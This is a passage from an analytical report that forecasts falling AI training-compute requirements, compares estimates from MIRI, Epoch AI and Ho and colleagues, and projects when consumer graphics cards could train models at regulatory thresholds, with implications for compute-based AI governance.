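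Much of the difference between MIRI's estimate and Ho and colleagues' arises because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes catching up with an ability that some model already has. That is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it can be done, can copy published methods and can train on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left out models known to have been distilled, and they followed the most capable models rather than the most efficient ones. Their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they switched to the models with the best methods for their time.

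The rest comes from a few extreme results. At one capability level, MIRI's method gives a reduction of 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives an example of how this can happen. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably just an inefficient model, but treating the difference as a trend gives a fivefold improvement every month, or 244 million-fold a year. The median of MIRI's slopes is much less sensitive to such cases and comes to 16-fold a year. Scher, who wrote the MIRI analysis, expects about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

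| Estimate | What it follows | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16-fold |
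| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level | 60-fold |

The relevant rate for consumer devices is the rate of catching up, since a hobbyist with a gaming card will be copying others rather than leading the field. That is a reason to expect a rate above sixfold. But the 60-fold figure depends heavily on outliers, and it partly reflects recent models doing well on tests that their developers trained them to pass, so it is more suitable as a fast case than as a forecast.

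### Running last year's best models on one card

People can already run very capable models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind. The lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
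| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, scored 74%.

Epoch AI allowed models of up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. Memory sets these limits. With 4-bit quantisation, a model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 27 billion parameters need 13.6 GiB (a gibibyte is slightly larger than a gigabyte). The model's record of the text so far takes another 6.6 GiB, and software takes about 2 GiB. The total just fits into the RTX 4090's 22.4 GiB.

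That calculation assumes texts of about 8,000 tokens, and reasoning models often generate longer ones. At 20,000 tokens, the record of the text takes up about 15 GiB, which would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 25 billion on an RTX 5090, unless the software compresses the record.

The true lag is probably longer than the lag measured on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. In users' votes, which are harder to prepare for, the lag was about five months longer. But single-card models were catching up in those votes, gaining 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80.

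Epoch AI doesn't seem to have repeated the study in 2026, judging from its research list, *Open-weight models*. It has updated a broader comparison of downloadable models of any size. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months. A downloadable model that fits on one card can be no better than the best downloadable model overall, so the single-card lag on Epoch AI's index is at least four months.

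A single consumer graphics card could be far behind the best AI models. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top downloadable models take up about 1 TB, or about 30 times the memory of an RTX 5090. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a leading Chinese model, in roughly 18 months. If this one person's forecast is right, one card is now at least a year and a half behind the best closed models.

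All of this concerns running a model, which takes far less computation than training one. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOP per token. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as generating 45 trillion tokens with it. Barnett writes that training one of the largest models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it.

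Separately, the cost of running a model of a given ability is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A regulator worried about misuse of existing models should look mainly at the memory counts, because those models are already available and only need a device that can hold them.

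### When would one card be enough to train?

The time until a single card can train an equally capable model in a year depends on the starting compute and the rate of decline:

**years = log(starting compute ÷ one card-year) ÷ log(yearly reduction)**

A developer might train a model in December 2026 with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, using the best methods of the time. As calculated earlier, the job would take 1,500 to 3,800 card-years on RTX 5090s today, depending on how fast they run. If the card-years needed fall sixfold a year, the lower figure, which assumes the faster speed, would fall to one card-year in log(1,500) ÷ log(6), or 4.1 years.

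| Yearly reduction in compute | Years until one card-year is enough | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.7 to 7.5 | 2033 to 2034 |
| 6-fold | 4.1 to 4.6 | 2031 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 to 3.6 | 2030 |
| 60-fold | 1.8 to 2.0 | late 2028 |

These dates are projections, and the trend may well not last that long. They also apply only to this level of ability. Matching a model trained using current methods and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a amount of compute like that of the largest runs of 2025, would take about two years longer at sixfold and one year longer at 60-fold.

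Faster cards hardly change the result. At the sixfold rate, one card would be enough about half a year sooner if the top gaming card kept improving 1.3-fold a year.

A small group of cards will be enough long before a single card is. If the number of RTX 5090s needed to train the model within a year falls sixfold annually, it will drop from 1,500 to about 250 after one year, 42 after two and seven after three. MIRI's proposed cluster limit allows 40 of them, so after about two years an owner could stay within the limit and train the model in little more than a year. If the number falls 60-fold annually, 25 cards would be enough after one year.

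Soon after one RTX 5090 can train the model in a year, slower devices can too. A card half as fast can do so once the compute requirement halves again, which takes less than five months if the requirement falls sixfold a year. The next table shows when devices at each speed level could train the model alone within a year, using the census counts for 2026.

| Speed level | Devices at or above it in 2026 | Years from now, 6-fold | Years from now, 60-fold |
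|---|---|---|---|
| 200 TFLOP/s | 1.5 million | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 TFLOP/s | 18 million | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 TFLOP/s | 56 million | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 TFLOP/s | 197 million | 5.8 | 2.5 |

A rule meant to cover every device that could train such a model in a year would cover none today. At the sixfold rate, it would have to cover 1.5 million devices in early 2031 and nearly 200 million less than two years later. The actual numbers would probably be higher, because more people will own fast devices by then. Slower devices may take somewhat longer than the table shows, since the oldest cards can't train in 8 bits and many have little memory.

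Limits on training runs have the same problem. If progress is sixfold a year, governments would have to lower the cap in MIRI's draft agreement from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^22 after two years to keep blocking the same abilities. In less than three years, the cap would fall to what one RTX 5090 can do in a year. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

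### What could break the trend

A simple check suggests that the projection is too fast. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If the requirement had fallen sixfold every year since then, an RTX 5090 could now train an equally capable model in under four hours. No published result seems to come close to that. If the requirement had fallen threefold a year, training would take two weeks, which is easier to believe.

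One likely reason is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000 for a modern transformer, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

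Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it. If it is lower for small runs, the requirement will fall more slowly as it approaches what one card can do. The experiments imply a rate of about 2.2-fold a year even at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, one card-year would become enough around 2036. The experiments left out later stages of training and didn't measure gains from better data, so the true rate could be higher.

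The trend also relies on larger models. Training a small model on a large one's answers, known as distillation, saves a lot of compute, but estimates of training compute usually leave out the large model's training. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation probably reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on narrow ones.

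Small models can absorb only so much this way. When DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller ones, their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell steeply with size:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

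One card-year is enough to train a model of about 3 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens, which is near the bottom of this table. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Small models are especially weak at recalling facts because they have less room to store them.

AI companies could also keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to chosen customers. This would make it harder for others to catch up with new models, but anyone can still use the large models already available for download as teachers. A ban on large training runs would have a similar effect. Small developers would have no stronger models to learn from, but they could still approach the level of existing ones.

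Progress could speed up as well. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, around the time developers began to build reasoning models. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a single year if AI systems took over AI research, though he expects a lack of computing power to hold progress back. An improvement that large would reduce a run of 10^25 FLOP to 10^20 FLOP, which would take about six days on one RTX 5090.

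Governments could try to slow the trend by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks this would be necessary for any pause of more than a few months. Such restrictions might be feasible while relatively few people can advance the field, since a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. Restricting human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.
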